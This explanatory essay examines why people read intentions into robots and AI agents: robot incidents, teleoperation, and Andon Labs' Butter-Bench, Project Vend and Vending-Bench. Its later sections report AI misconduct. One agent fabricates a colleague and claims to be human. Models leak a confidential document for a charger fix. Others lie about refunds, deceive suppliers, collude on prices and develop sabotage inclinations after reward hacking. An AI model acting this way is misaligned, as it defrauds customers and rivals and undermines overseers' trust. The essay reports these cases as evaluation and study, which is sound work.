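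At most 140 comments, or only about 7 per cent of the total, attributed thoughts, traits or feelings to the robots. Even that share may be inflated, because the search words favoured videos of robots that looked lost or puzzling. Also, a person who writes "poor little guy" may not believe that the robot is unhappy. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) points out that people say very different things about the same robot depending on how a researcher elicits the answer.

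Some of the comments do look like genuine attempts to diagnose the robots' behaviour. In 98, people wondered why a robot behaved as it did, and 85 of those offered an explanation, such as that a robot crossed a lawn because it was repeating an earlier route. Only six were about what the robot would do next. Another 62 discussed whether a person or a computer was in control, and 41 of those assumed a human was driving, although some of the robots drove themselves and others had human help.

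The most useful information would therefore have been simple, such as whether the robot was waiting for traffic, was stuck, or had changed its route and nobody was in its way. A robot could also show whether a remote operator has taken over, which would help witnesses as well as passers-by. Yu and colleagues warn that people usually see a delivery robot only for a moment, so long text or speech would not work. They suggest giving more detail when someone asks or keeps looking at the robot. Such signals might have spared some drivers from reversing, though the study did not test any.

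People explain each other's behaviour by character when the real cause is the situation, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. *A robot's sense-making of fallacies and rhetorical tropes* (2019) applies this idea to robots. In its example, a user whose robot looks away during a conversation thinks it is not in the mood, when its camera may be broken. A robot's behaviour seems to strongly influence whether people attribute a mind to it. *Mental state attribution to educational robots* (2023) cites a review by Thellman and colleagues in which 31 studies linked the two.

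### The robot that cheated at rock-paper-scissors

"No Fair!! An Interaction with a Cheating Robot" (Short, Hart, Vu and Scassellati, 2010) reports a Yale experiment that tested which behaviour makes people see an intention. People played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot called Nico. Hart's teaching slides, *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, describe the three conditions. In the control condition, the robot played fairly. In the "verbal cheat" condition, it falsely announced in three rounds that it had won. In the "action cheat" condition, it changed its hand to the winning gesture in three rounds before claiming victory.

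Suppose a player shows paper and the robot shows rock. In the verbal cheat, the robot keeps its hand as rock but declares itself the winner. In the action cheat, it changes its hand to scissors before declaring itself the winner. Players who heard the false announcement tended to take it for a malfunction, while those who saw the hand change called it cheating. The hand change also made players more engaged and more inclined to treat the robot as an agent, meaning something that acts on intentions. Players in the fair game were bored.

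Both cheats gave the robot the same undeserved win, so the players were judging more than the result. A false announcement could come from a scoring bug, but changing rock to scissors looks as though the robot noticed it was losing and picked the one gesture that would win. This resembles the pursuit of a misaligned goal, so it was reasonable to suspect one.

The suspicion was still wrong, because one of the researchers was secretly controlling the robot. The intention behind the changed hand belonged to the people running the experiment. Similarly, if a remote operator is steering a delivery robot, an onlooker who sees it make a cunning turn may mistake the operator's intention for the robot's.

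In a 2015 follow-up by Litoiu and colleagues, the robot changed its gesture to win, lose or tie, which separated the hand movement from its purpose. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) reports that people were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in the other versions. So to have this effect, a strange movement had to benefit the robot, as driving away from a dented car might seem to.

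Yasuda and colleagues then asked whether any rude behaviour would have the same effect. Eighty people, 20 in each condition, played 30 rounds against a robot that a researcher controlled from outside the room. Depending on the condition, the robot twice responded to losing by changing its gesture to win, swearing, insulting the player or, as a control, saying it needed to stretch its hand. Cheating, swearing and insults all provoked strong reactions, but swearing and insults mostly amused people, while cheating produced more anger, confusion and surprise. Players in the cheating condition spoke 35 per cent of their words during the two rounds in which the robot cheated, compared with 15 per cent in the equivalent rounds for insults, 10 per cent for swearing and 7 per cent for the hand stretch.

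After the game, players were more likely to describe the robot as an agent if it had cheated than if it had stretched its hand. Cheating did not differ significantly from swearing or insults on this measure, so the experiment does not establish that cheating has a stronger effect than either. With 20 people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The effect also looks weaker on video, which is how most of the public sees an odd delivery robot. In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) showed people clips of a human or a robot playing Battleship, a board game in which each player tries to hit the other's hidden ships. In the dishonest version, the player moved a ship out of the line of fire and called the shot a miss. The researchers analysed 179 people's ratings of the player's intentionality on a seven-point scale. Cheating raised the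 human's rating from 5.02 to 5.81 and the robot's from 4.91 to 5.29, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The honest robot scored almost as high as the honest human, which may mean that viewers readily see intention in a robot playing a game or, as Ullman and colleagues suggest, that the question confused them.

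## Three humanoid robots in public: a dance, a hug and a fall

A humanoid robot has arms, so its odd movements often resemble human actions such as slapping or hugging. Three videos of such movements spread widely between December 2025 and April 2026. Viewers could see what each robot did but not what had started the movement. In at least one case, a person had probably started it by pressing a button.

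### The dance in Cupertino

The best-documented case comes from a Cupertino, California, branch of Haidilao, a Chinese hot-pot chain where diners cook their food in broth at the table. According to *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026), an employee said the restaurant's humanoid robot greets customers, dances, gives high-fives and makes a heart shape with its hands. It does not serve meals. A video of the incident spread in mid-March 2026, a few weeks after it happened.

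KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes the two-minute recording. At first the robot waves its arms and kicks its legs while diners laugh and film. Then it gets too close to a table and slaps it, sending chopsticks and sauce flying. An employee tries and fails to pull it away, and two more come to help. The robot marches in place while all three hold it, and finally freezes in the middle of a dance move.

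Ngo adds that the staff had to duck repeatedly to avoid the robot's sauce-covered hands. Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying* reports that it carried on for another minute with a cheerful expression. It was wearing a bib that read "I'm good".

The employee said the only damage was a few spilled sauces. But ThePrint's *A robot went rogue at a Chinese food restaurant in California* points out that a bowl of hot broth could have caused severe burns.

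### Two accounts of the same dance

Haidilao said in a statement to NBC News that the robot's actions were preprogrammed and that it "was not malfunctioning or out of control" (eWeek, *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*, 2026). The company also said that the robot was closer to a table than usual because a guest had asked for it (Min, *Dancing robot performance goes awry, sending plates and chopsticks flying*, 2026).

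The employee gave a different explanation to The Mercury News, a local newspaper. The Daily Beast's *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos* quotes her as saying that someone had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space".

| | Haidilao | The employee |
|---|---|---|
| Which dance was it? | A preprogrammed one | A vigorous one, started by accident |
| Where was the robot? | Near a table, at a guest's request | In a tight space |
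| What went wrong? | Limited space affected its movement | Human error |

The company's and the employee's accounts can both be true, because the company explained why the robot was near the table and the employee explained why it was moving so violently. The "crazy dance" was presumably preprogrammed too, and a robot that performs it when someone presses the button is working correctly.

The accident may have needed both the vigorous dance and the nearby table. Suppose the robot's hands reach 60 centimetres from its body, and its ordinary dance moves it up to 30 centimetres from its starting point. A table 1 metre from that point is just out of reach. If the vigorous dance moves the robot 70 centimetres, its hands can reach 30 centimetres past the table's edge. With these invented figures, the ordinary dance would be harmless near the table, and so would the vigorous one in an open space.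 Haidilao could measure the real figures by running both dances beside a cardboard table.

The two accounts differ on who was responsible. Haidilao's statement mentions a guest's request but no mistaken button press, while the employee blamed the button press. It is also unclear who pressed the button. The Daily Beast and ABC7's *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) say it was a member of staff, but the employee is quoted as saying only "someone". Boran, in *The robot didn't go rogue*, reports that Haidilao later described the robot as being in "celebration mode", which may refer to the same vigorous dance.

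Neither account involves a fault in the robot, although the OECD's AI-generated entry *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California* (2026) calls the event a malfunction.

### Why it kept dancing while three people held it

The customer who filmed the robot captioned her video "Three people couldn't hold it back!", which makes it sound as if the robot was fighting the staff. According to KTVU, she later said that the robot had been too close to the table and did not seem to hit it on purpose.

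Her second description fits how a preprogrammed dance usually works. The routine is a list of joint positions with a time for each, and the motors push the limbs towards each position in turn. If someone grabs an arm, the motors keep pushing towards the listed positions until the routine ends, unless an engineer has added a rule that stops the dance on contact. The robot's balance software may make it look even more like the robot is struggling, since a humanoid pulled backwards has to step to stay upright.

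A robot trying to get free would have changed its movements in response to how people held it, for instance by twisting out of the grip of whoever held its neck strap, but this one marched in place. A robot trying to hit the table would have moved or reached toward the table when staff pulled it back, and none of the descriptions of the video mention that.

So the likely cause is an interface fault that made a vigorous dance too easy to start and too hard to stop, in a place the robot's specification did not cover. A misaligned goal would add nothing to the explanation that the button and the table already provide.

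### What to repair

If Haidilao's account is right, the restaurant needs a rule about where the robot may dance. Staff could mark a patch of floor large enough for the most vigorous dance and refuse requests to move the robot out of it. Boran argues that customers will always crowd and tease a robot, so staff training should assume this, and the robot should be designed not to perform outside its safe space. That would require a sensor to detect nearby tables and a rule that blocks the dance when one is detected. An automatic block would also help on a busy evening, when staff may find it hard to say no to a guest.

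The employee's account suggests a different fix. If one tap on a phone starts the vigorous dance, the app could ask for confirmation and remind the user to clear the area. But people stop reading a question they see forty times an evening, so the app should ask only before the vigorous dance or put that button on a separate screen.

Neither change would have helped once the robot was hitting the table. At that point, staff needed a stop control they could find. *Restaurant Re-Deploys Robot After Dishware-Smashing Freakout* (Landymore) describes an employee looking through her phone while trying to restrain the robot, possibly to disable it. To stop a robot this way, someone has to have the right phone, unlock it, open the app and find the control, all while the robot's arm swings close to her head. *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance* (Jacobs)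 quotes a Reddit user who asked why there was no big red button on the robot's back.

The American Bazaar says the robot "appears to be" an AgiBot X2 and suggests that it may have a kill switch that the staff did not know how to use. eWeek reports that Joanna Stern, a technology analyst for NBC News, said that it had to have one, but this seems to be an assumption about such robots in general. A switch would not have helped the three employees if they did not know about it. Boran wants stopping the robot to be "obvious, immediate, and practiced", and practising takes only a few minutes of staff time.

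If the red button on a two-legged humanoid cuts power to the motors, the robot can collapse, perhaps onto a table with boiling broth on it. A safer button would make the robot hold its pose or lower itself slowly while someone grips the strap.

Haidilao seems to have changed the robot's placement first. The robot is back in service near the entrance, where it greets customers, and ABC7 reports that it is "dancing slower". The company called the robot "part of a pilot set-up", according to SFist's *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts In Restaurant Was From Cupertino* (2026). A pilot can reveal that staff can't find the off switch, but it is better to discover this before the restaurant opens.

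Another dancing humanoid did hurt someone that month. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), also an AI-generated summary, describes a robot in a Chinese shopping mall that failed to detect a child, struck the child in the face with its arm and continued its routine. A dance routine that doesn't adjust for a table won't adjust for a child either, unless someone adds a way for the robot to detect people and stop.

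### The hug in Xi'an

On 23 April 2026, a humanoid robot danced with a student club at the sports day of Xi'an Eurasia University in China. During the dance, it turned round, approached a student in costume and put both arms around her. *機器人表演突熊抱學生妹Coser不放 工作人員急上前拉開* (魏, 2026) reports that she tried to push it away but could not. Staff pulled it off her, and it went on dancing. The student was unhurt and later declined interviews.

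Some people online asked whether the robot had become conscious. Others suspected that somebody was controlling it or that the hug was a planned stunt. The university and the company that supplied the robot both denied planning the hug.

Most accounts trace the story to Upstream News, a Chinese news outlet. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns*, credits Global Times instead, but 魏 was already citing Upstream News on 24 April, the day after the event. World Journal's *陝高校機器人突轉身抱住女生* (2026) closely summarises that report. A university employee told Upstream News that, as far as they understood at the time, the robot "got it wrong by itself", and agreed that this meant a program fault. The company, run by a former student of the university, blamed signal interference from too many drones at the venue and called the hug an unexpected "cute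 moment".

United Daily News' *有自我意識？陸校園機器人表演「突轉身抱女學生」引騷動* (2026) adds that the company named the 2.4 and 5.8 gigahertz radio bands. Many drones use these bands, as do Wi-Fi and many remote controls, so interference is plausible, but it does not obviously explain a hug. Digital radio messages usually carry a check value, and the receiver discards any message that fails the check, so interference tends to delay or lose commands and very rarely turns one command into another. According to am730's *陝西校園表演機械人失控 突轉身熊抱女生惹疑慮* (2026), people online also asked why interference would make a robot interact with a person.

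The company's explanation could still work if the robot ended up in the wrong place. If it walks at half a metre a second and the command to stop arrives two seconds late, it travels a metre too far, which could put it beside the student. If the next dance step brings both arms together, the robot would then hug the student. But this requires that the robot was taking commands by radio during the dance. If the whole routine was stored on board, the drones would have mattered much less.

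Gao Huan, a researcher at Chongqing Normal University, gave Upstream News several other possible explanations. A stage robot usually follows a script of movements, so it could touch someone by accident if it misjudged its position or if the performer stood in the wrong place. He added that interference could make such errors worse. According to United Daily News, Gao also said that the public information was insufficient. He warned against reading the hug as a sign of independent awareness.

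The interference explanation is possible but poorly supported. It comes from the company that supplied the robot, which had an interest in blaming the drones. The reports cite no measurements or records from the robot, and the university returned it to the company after the show, so independent engineers had little chance to examine it. OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* still gives interference as the cause without qualification.

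The company could test its explanation by repeating the dance with a padded dummy in the student's place, first with the drones grounded and then with them flying. If the robot hugs the dummy both times, the cause is in the script or in where the dummy stands. If it hugs the dummy only when the drones are flying, the company is probably right. Moving the dummy aside would help show whether the hug was an accident or was aimed at the student. If the robot closes its arms on empty air, it was following the script. If it turns towards the dummy's new position, something in its software is tracking people.

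The robot went back to dancing, which fits a script better than the idea that it was trying to hold on to the student, since it would then probably have approached her again. Someone may also have triggered the hug by remote control, and neither the video nor the company's denial of a planned stunt rules that out.

Gao thought it was more important to ask why a robot already moving abnormally could still reach a person. News Arena's *Humanoid robot hug turns heads at China dance event* (2026) lists the precautions he recommended, including rehearsals, safety distances, human supervision and an emergency stop. These would help whatever caused the hug, so organisers can adopt them before the cause is known.

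### The fall in Miami

In December 2025, Tesla showed its humanoid robot Optimus at an event in Miami called "Autonomy Visualized". One robot was handing out bottles of water when it knocked some off the table, raised both hands towards its head and fell over backwards. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that, to many viewers, the gesture looked like someone taking off a virtual-reality headset. The robot was not wearing a headset, so they guessed that a hidden operator was wearing one.

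The guess makes sense because, in this kind of remote operation, the robot copies the operator's movements. The operator wears a headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras and tracks the operator's head. Hand controllers, gloves or a motion-capture suit track the arms. Software converts the operator's position into joint angles that suit the robot's body, and sends new ones many times a second. If the operator reaches for a bottle, so does the robot. The robot also copies movements not meant for it, such as scratching an itch, unless the operator disconnects first.

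People can now control a humanoid robot with their own movements at public events. In September 2026, Southwest Petroleum University in China welcomed new students with a humanoid called Xiaoxin. China Education News Network's *“赛博学长”亮相新生报到现场* (2026) describes students putting on VR glasses and making the robot copy their movements. Xiaoxin also performed tai chi and chatted with visitors using a language model. Someone arriving halfway through would have had trouble telling whether a wave came from a stored routine or from a student in VR glasses.

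If an operator in Miami pulled off the headset without disconnecting, they would have raised both hands to their head, and the robot would have done the same. The robot could then have fallen if the tracking data jumped or stopped. This is a guess, because Tesla has not published details of the system used at the event.

Observers were more suspicious because of Tesla's history. At its "We, Robot" event in October 2024, people remotely controlled some of the Optimus robots that served drinks and played rock-paper-scissors with guests. Tesla had not advertised this, but one robot told a guest that a human was assisting it. Quiroz-Gutierrez also notes that Tesla has trained its robots with workers in motion-capture suits and VR headsets.

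That training suggests another explanation that would not require an operator in Miami. If some of the recordings ended with a worker taking off the headset, and nobody trimmed them, a learned policy might copy the gesture along with the useful movements. The robot might also have raised its arms to keep its balance, although the video reportedly shows the hands rising before the fall. Both alternatives are speculative, and neither explains the scene as simply as an operator who had just seen the bottles fall and wanted to stop.

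Tesla has not confirmed any of these explanations. It did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment, and BGR's *Tesla Optimus Robot's Public Failure Has To Be Seen To Be Believed* later reported that neither the company nor its chief executive, Elon Musk, had commented. Musk had said in October 2025 that Optimus was doing kung fu through "AI, not tele-operated", but he was talking about other demonstrations. Video shows the gesture and the fall, and Tesla is known to have used remote operators before. It is reasonable to infer that someone was operating this robot, but this is unconfirmed. Tesla could check by looking at its log of incoming commands.

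If the inference is correct, the robot's apparent despair over the bottles was a copy of someone taking off a headset, not an emotion or an expression that a designer had chosen.

### Other people at the controls

Sometimes the person controlling a robot doesn't work for its maker. On 11 October 2026, a humanoid about 120 centimetres tall approached a 16-year-old girl from behind outside a fast-food restaurant in Cologne, Germany. It reportedly touched her and made obscene gestures, and she screamed and moved away. According to China.com's *疑似被人操控触摸少女臀部，并做出不雅动* (2026), police later found the robot in the boot of a car. They were treating its 16-year-old owner and his 19-year-old companion as suspects, but had not charged them. The police said the two had filmed the incident and streamed it on social media.

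The police seized the robot and two phones, and were trying to find out whether somebody had programmed its movements in advance or controlled them live. In either case the movements would trace back to a person, though headlines about the robot's "arrest" made it sound like the offender. Similarly, officers in Macau escorted a robot away after it startled an elderly woman. According to a headline in 星岛头条's *AI觉醒？运动会表演突失控 机械人「熊抱」女学生惹虚惊* (2026), the police gave the person controlling it a warning.

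In Cologne the suspects included the robot's owner, but a stranger can also control a robot. In 2024, intruders took over some robot vacuums made by the Chinese company Ecovacs and used them to shout abuse at their owners. An owner who did not know about the intruders might have wrongly blamed a faulty voice file, a language model with an unpleasant persona or even a hostile goal.

The question of who caused a movement has to come before any question about what the machine is aiming for, because a person at the controls can vary their methods, respond to what people do and try again after a setback. Those same signs would otherwise point to a misaligned goal. A counterfactual test can mislead for the same reason. If the owner of a hacked robot vacuum moves it to another room and it shouts about something new there, the intruder may have looked around through its camera. The owner has to cut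 off outside access before testing the vacuum's own software, and retraining that software would not stop the intruder from logging in again.

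## Language models running an office robot and an office shop

In 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by giving them real jobs, let a language model decide what a small office robot did. The model wrote text as it worked, including a musical about a failed charger. When it behaved oddly, the researchers had pages of its output to read, which nobody had for the humanoids in Cupertino or Xi'an.

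### How the robot worked

The robot in *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) is a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled machine with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. Its built-in software draws maps, plans paths and avoids obstacles. The researchers chose a simple body so that they could test the orchestrator without needing a learned executor.

The scaffold sent the language model a description of the robot's situation. The model reasoned in writing and picked one action, the robot carried it out, and the scaffold sent back the result. This loop then repeated. The available actions were to drive a set distance, rotate, take a photo, go to a point on the map, message people in the office, wait, or return to the charging dock. To deliver butter, for example, the model might send the robot to a point on the map, take a photo on arrival, message someone that the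 butter was there, and wait for somebody to take it.

### Twenty-five attempts to dock

During early development, the robot's battery was running down and its charging dock malfunctioned. Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, was controlling the robot. It was instructed to redock, working step by step with the available tools.

Its first reply was a good fault report. It reported a timeout error when trying to dock, and said the battery was at 19 per cent and not charging. It suggested that the robot's sensors might not be able to detect the dock, recommended that a person move the robot closer if the problem continued, and asked whether to try again.

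The next message repeated the instruction word for word, without answering the question. The second attempt also failed. This time the model recommended that somebody look for obstacles and check the dock's power supply.

Sharrock and colleagues leave out the next part of the log, so it is unclear when the jokes began. The log resumes at a reply that the model numbered 21 and headed "kernel panic". In it, the model labelled every battery reading as corrupted memory, announced that the system had become conscious and chosen chaos, and borrowed the line that the computer HAL uses to refuse an order in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

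The model kept receiving the same instruction, and its replies grew more elaborate. Reply 22 was a question about whether a robot that docks in an empty room makes a sound. Reply 23 was a set of therapy notes for a patient with "docking anxiety", which included the detail that the patient's insurance did not cover infinite loops. Reply 24 was a play with the battery as a character and invented reviews at the end. Reply 25 was a musical with a song about the dock, set to the tune of "Memory" from *Cats*.

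The battery readings are odd, though retellings of the story rarely mention them. The model gave the charge as 19 per cent in both its first report and the musical. The voltage and drain, first given in the second report, were also unchanged in the musical, at 14.11 volts and 0.91 amps. If each attempt took a minute and the battery held 2 amp-hours, 25 attempts would have used about 0.38 amp-hours, or 19 per cent of its capacity, and the battery would have run out during the musical. Those two figures are invented, but a draining battery should show some change, at least in voltage. Either the attempts took only seconds, or the status reading had frozen, or the model had stopped checking and was copying the numbers from its earlier replies. In the last case, the robot may no longer have been trying to dock. A record of the commands sent would show which explanation is right.

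### The dock, the loop and the character

The broken dock started the episode, and a working one would have ended it at the first attempt. But the fault doesn't explain why the model wrote a musical, since an ordinary robot vacuum with the same fault would stop and flash a light.

The scaffold made the problem much worse by repeating one instruction whatever the model replied, and it seems to have given the model no way to stop. Sharrock and colleagues list a tool for waiting in the finished benchmark but none for declaring a task impossible, though the earlier version may have differed. This is an interface fault, because the model's first two replies contained what a technician needed and nothing in the loop acted on them. A rule that stopped the loop after three failures and alerted a person would have prevented everything that followed.

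The repetition probably also affected the writing. A language model continues the text it is given, and by the twentieth attempt that text was mostly the same failure repeated. Once one reply contained a joke and a loop number, the model had a pattern to continue in the next. The numbered headings suggest that each reply built on the last.

The jokes came from the model's training, which included many stories about robots. Gemini 2.5 Pro also drew on such stories, though none of its hardware was broken. The benchmark is named after a scene in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* in which a robot despairs on learning that its only purpose is to pass butter. When the researchers told Gemini to "pass the butter", it replied with the cartoon robot's lines instead of fetching the butter, then said it was not that robot and offered to help with something else.

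Claude Sonnet 3.5 does not seem to have been pursuing an aim of its own. A system with a misaligned goal varies its means when circumstances change, but here only the text changed. Every late reply ended with a call for technical support, whether an exorcist, a therapist or a stage manager, so the comedy may have been an increasingly insistent request for help. Even then, the aim was still to get back on the dock, as the operator had asked, and the plain reports had requested help more clearly.

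Sharrock and colleagues were concerned at first, but they could not recreate the behaviour in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt to charge. This suggests that the behaviour depended on the model as well as the loop. But the researchers do not report repeating the failure with Claude Sonnet 3.5, so the musical may have been rare even for that model.

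The incident gave the researchers an idea for a test. They made newer models believe that the battery was low and the charger broken, then offered to fix the charger in exchange for misconduct, such as sending a picture of a confidential document on an open laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, possibly without understanding that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to send the picture but revealed the laptop's location. The researchers report no comparison with a fully charged robot, so the threat of a flat battery may have made no difference.

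### Butter for an empty chair

The finished benchmark tested six models, not including Claude Sonnet 3.5, on six tasks with five attempts at each. Three people also steered the robot through the tasks, with the same tools and no knowledge of the office layout. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent, and the people averaged 95 per cent. The middle column below shows the average of the six models' published scores.

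| Task | Six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which one holds butter | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user has taken the butter | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 20% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 27% | 100% |

The social tasks produced behaviour that a bystander could easily misread. In one, the user had left the desk marked on the map, and the robot was supposed to notice this and ask where they were. No model did so in any attempt. In another, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and went back to its dock six seconds later, before anyone could have picked it up. That would look rude in a person, but the model had just not used the waiting tool. People found this task difficult too, succeeding only half the time according to Sharrock and colleagues, which suggests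 that the messaging system caused some of the difficulty.

One robot drove down the stairs while trying to warn the staff about them. The model had identified the stairs as a danger and moved closer to photograph them, but it controlled the distance badly and went over the edge. Without the model's written reasoning, this would have looked like recklessness or something worse.

These results are from October 2025, and Anthropic alone has released several generations of models since. With five attempts per task, one extra success moves a model's score on that task by 20 points, so small differences between the models mean little. Extra training for robots did not obviously help. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind tuned for reasoning about the physical world, scored 27 per cent overall, below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro.

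### The shopkeeper who claimed to own a blazer

Andon Labs had built the robot's scaffold by extending one it used for shops. In spring 2025, the company and Anthropic let a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and used the messaging service Slack to talk to customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs staff filled the shelves when it asked them to.

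The prompt described the model as the owner of a vending machine and instructed it to make a profit. It also gave the model a name, an email address and a "home office", but explicitly stated that the model was a digital agent and that humans would do the physical work.

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person worked there. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. During the night it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon The Simpsons.

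The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

The episode ended on 1 April, when Claudius's notes recorded a meeting with security that never took place. According to the notes, Claudius learned there that somebody had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. It gave this explanation to the confused employees, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

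Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the confusion or how Claudius recovered. It notes that the set-up was somewhat deceptive, since Claudius was talking to people through Slack when it had been led to expect email.

Claudius's notes may have contributed. It kept them because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. If a false statement got into the notes, it would look like a fact when Claudius reread them the next day. That would help explain how one invented colleague could lead to an invented contract signing, and why an invented meeting could end the episode. Anthropic could check this by comparing the notes with the messages that followed.

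A hidden aim is a poor explanation. An agent trying to pass as human should avoid promising to deliver snacks in a blazer, because that promise will expose it within hours. It would also have little reason to contact security. The claim could still have caused harm, since a customer might have waited for the delivery and a real supplier might have lost a contract over "Sarah".

### What changed in the second phase

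Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up report from December, mentions no second blazer episode. But Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed several things at once:

- They replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5.
- They rewrote the instructions and added tools, including customer records and a display of what each item had cost.
- They required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them.
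- They added a merchandise agent called Clothius and a chief executive called Seymour Cash, another language model.

Any of these could have prevented another identity crisis. The lack of a second one may also be chance, since one episode in a month is too little evidence to estimate how often they happen.

The shop became more profitable, which Anthropic credits largely to the required procedures. The chief executive was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it arrived, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that many of the remaining problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. That would be a learned habit, and a poor way to pursue profit, because it lost the shop money.

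Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the new executive, Seymour Cash, had been exchanging messages with Claudius all night. The messages congratulated the business on "eternal transcendence" and an infinite pipeline of sales across four continents, when its actual total was $527. As with the redocking robot, each message exaggerated the one before it, and nobody was there to end the conversation. Two instances of much the same model may be especially prone to this because neither brings a different tone. Anthropic eventually stopped it with firmer prompts.

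### Characters that training selects

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a general explanation for this kind of human-like behaviour. They argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. It predicts a courtroom scene better if it can work out what a nervous witness would say. It therefore learns to simulate people, fictional characters and, since the text includes science fiction, robots. In post-training, developers steer the model towards answers that suit a helpful assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, a user of the resulting model is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

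This would explain why a model can seem frustrated when nobody has trained it to. The forum version of *The persona selection model* gives the example of an assistant struggling with a task, which is close to what happened at the charging dock. Anthropic's shorter version for general readers uses the blazer as an example. On this account, text about a shop owner with a name, an email address and a home office is usually about a human, and humans wear clothes, so the model kept writing what its character would say after that character had changed.

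Some experimental evidence supports this. *The Persona Selection Model*, a third-party summary, reports that when researchers trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, it also showed other bad behaviour, including an inclination to sabotage. Cheating apparently implied a malicious character, and the model took on that character's other traits. If the training had produced only a narrow habit, the bad behaviour should have been limited to cheating on coding tasks.

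The account's main weakness is that it can explain almost any behaviour after the event. If the robot had prayed to the dock or sworn at it, some fictional robot would have matched. An operator needs to know in advance which character will appear and when, but the account explains the musical and the blazer only in hindsight. The coding experiment is better evidence because the account's prediction there could have failed.

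The Assistant may also be too vague a character to predict much, including what it would do at a broken dock. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an otherwise sympathetic commentary, argues that most AI companies other than Anthropic have put almost no effort into making the Assistant coherent. The account also leaves open whether it will hold as companies do more post-training. A reward signal can shape a model's style directly, and a quirk that arises this way need not belong to any character.

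A model's behaviour can be harmful even if it comes from a persona. A fictional character can have goals and scheme to achieve them, and a model playing a ruthless shopkeeper with access to a real till can overcharge real customers.

### Shopkeepers that fixed prices

Andon Labs also runs simulated shops, where the later models were much less friendly and generous. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the main simulation, in which a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and deals with suppliers, prices, fees and disruptions. A model's score is its average over five runs. In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

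Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in February 2026. It started with $500, according to Futurism, and finished with an average of $8,017.59, compared with the previous best of $5,478.16. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, which gives these figures, says the model did this partly by telling a customer it had processed a refund when it had not. Claude World, an unofficial site about Anthropic's models, reports that the model got a 40 per cent discount from one supplier by claiming to be a loyal customer who bought exclusively from them, when it was also ordering from competitors. In its review of the year, the model listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies.

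Andon Labs has since tested each new Claude model for the same conduct, and its findings do not move steadily in one direction:

| Model | Fixing prices with rivals | Deceiving customers or suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Yes, but less often | Andon Labs found none |
| Fable 5 (June 2026) | Yes, more often than Opus 4.8 | Yes |

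Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Opus 4.8 agreed to a rival's proposal to coordinate prices and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. The model first considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, since the simulation included a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, and decided that the rules did not forbid coordinating prices. In other runs, it turned such offers down, apparently to avoid a penalty. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons for refusing.

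Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing in five competitive runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also told a supplier about a cheaper quote that did not exist, and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so it could control that competitor's prices. In one run it called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later proposed it as "market stabilization".

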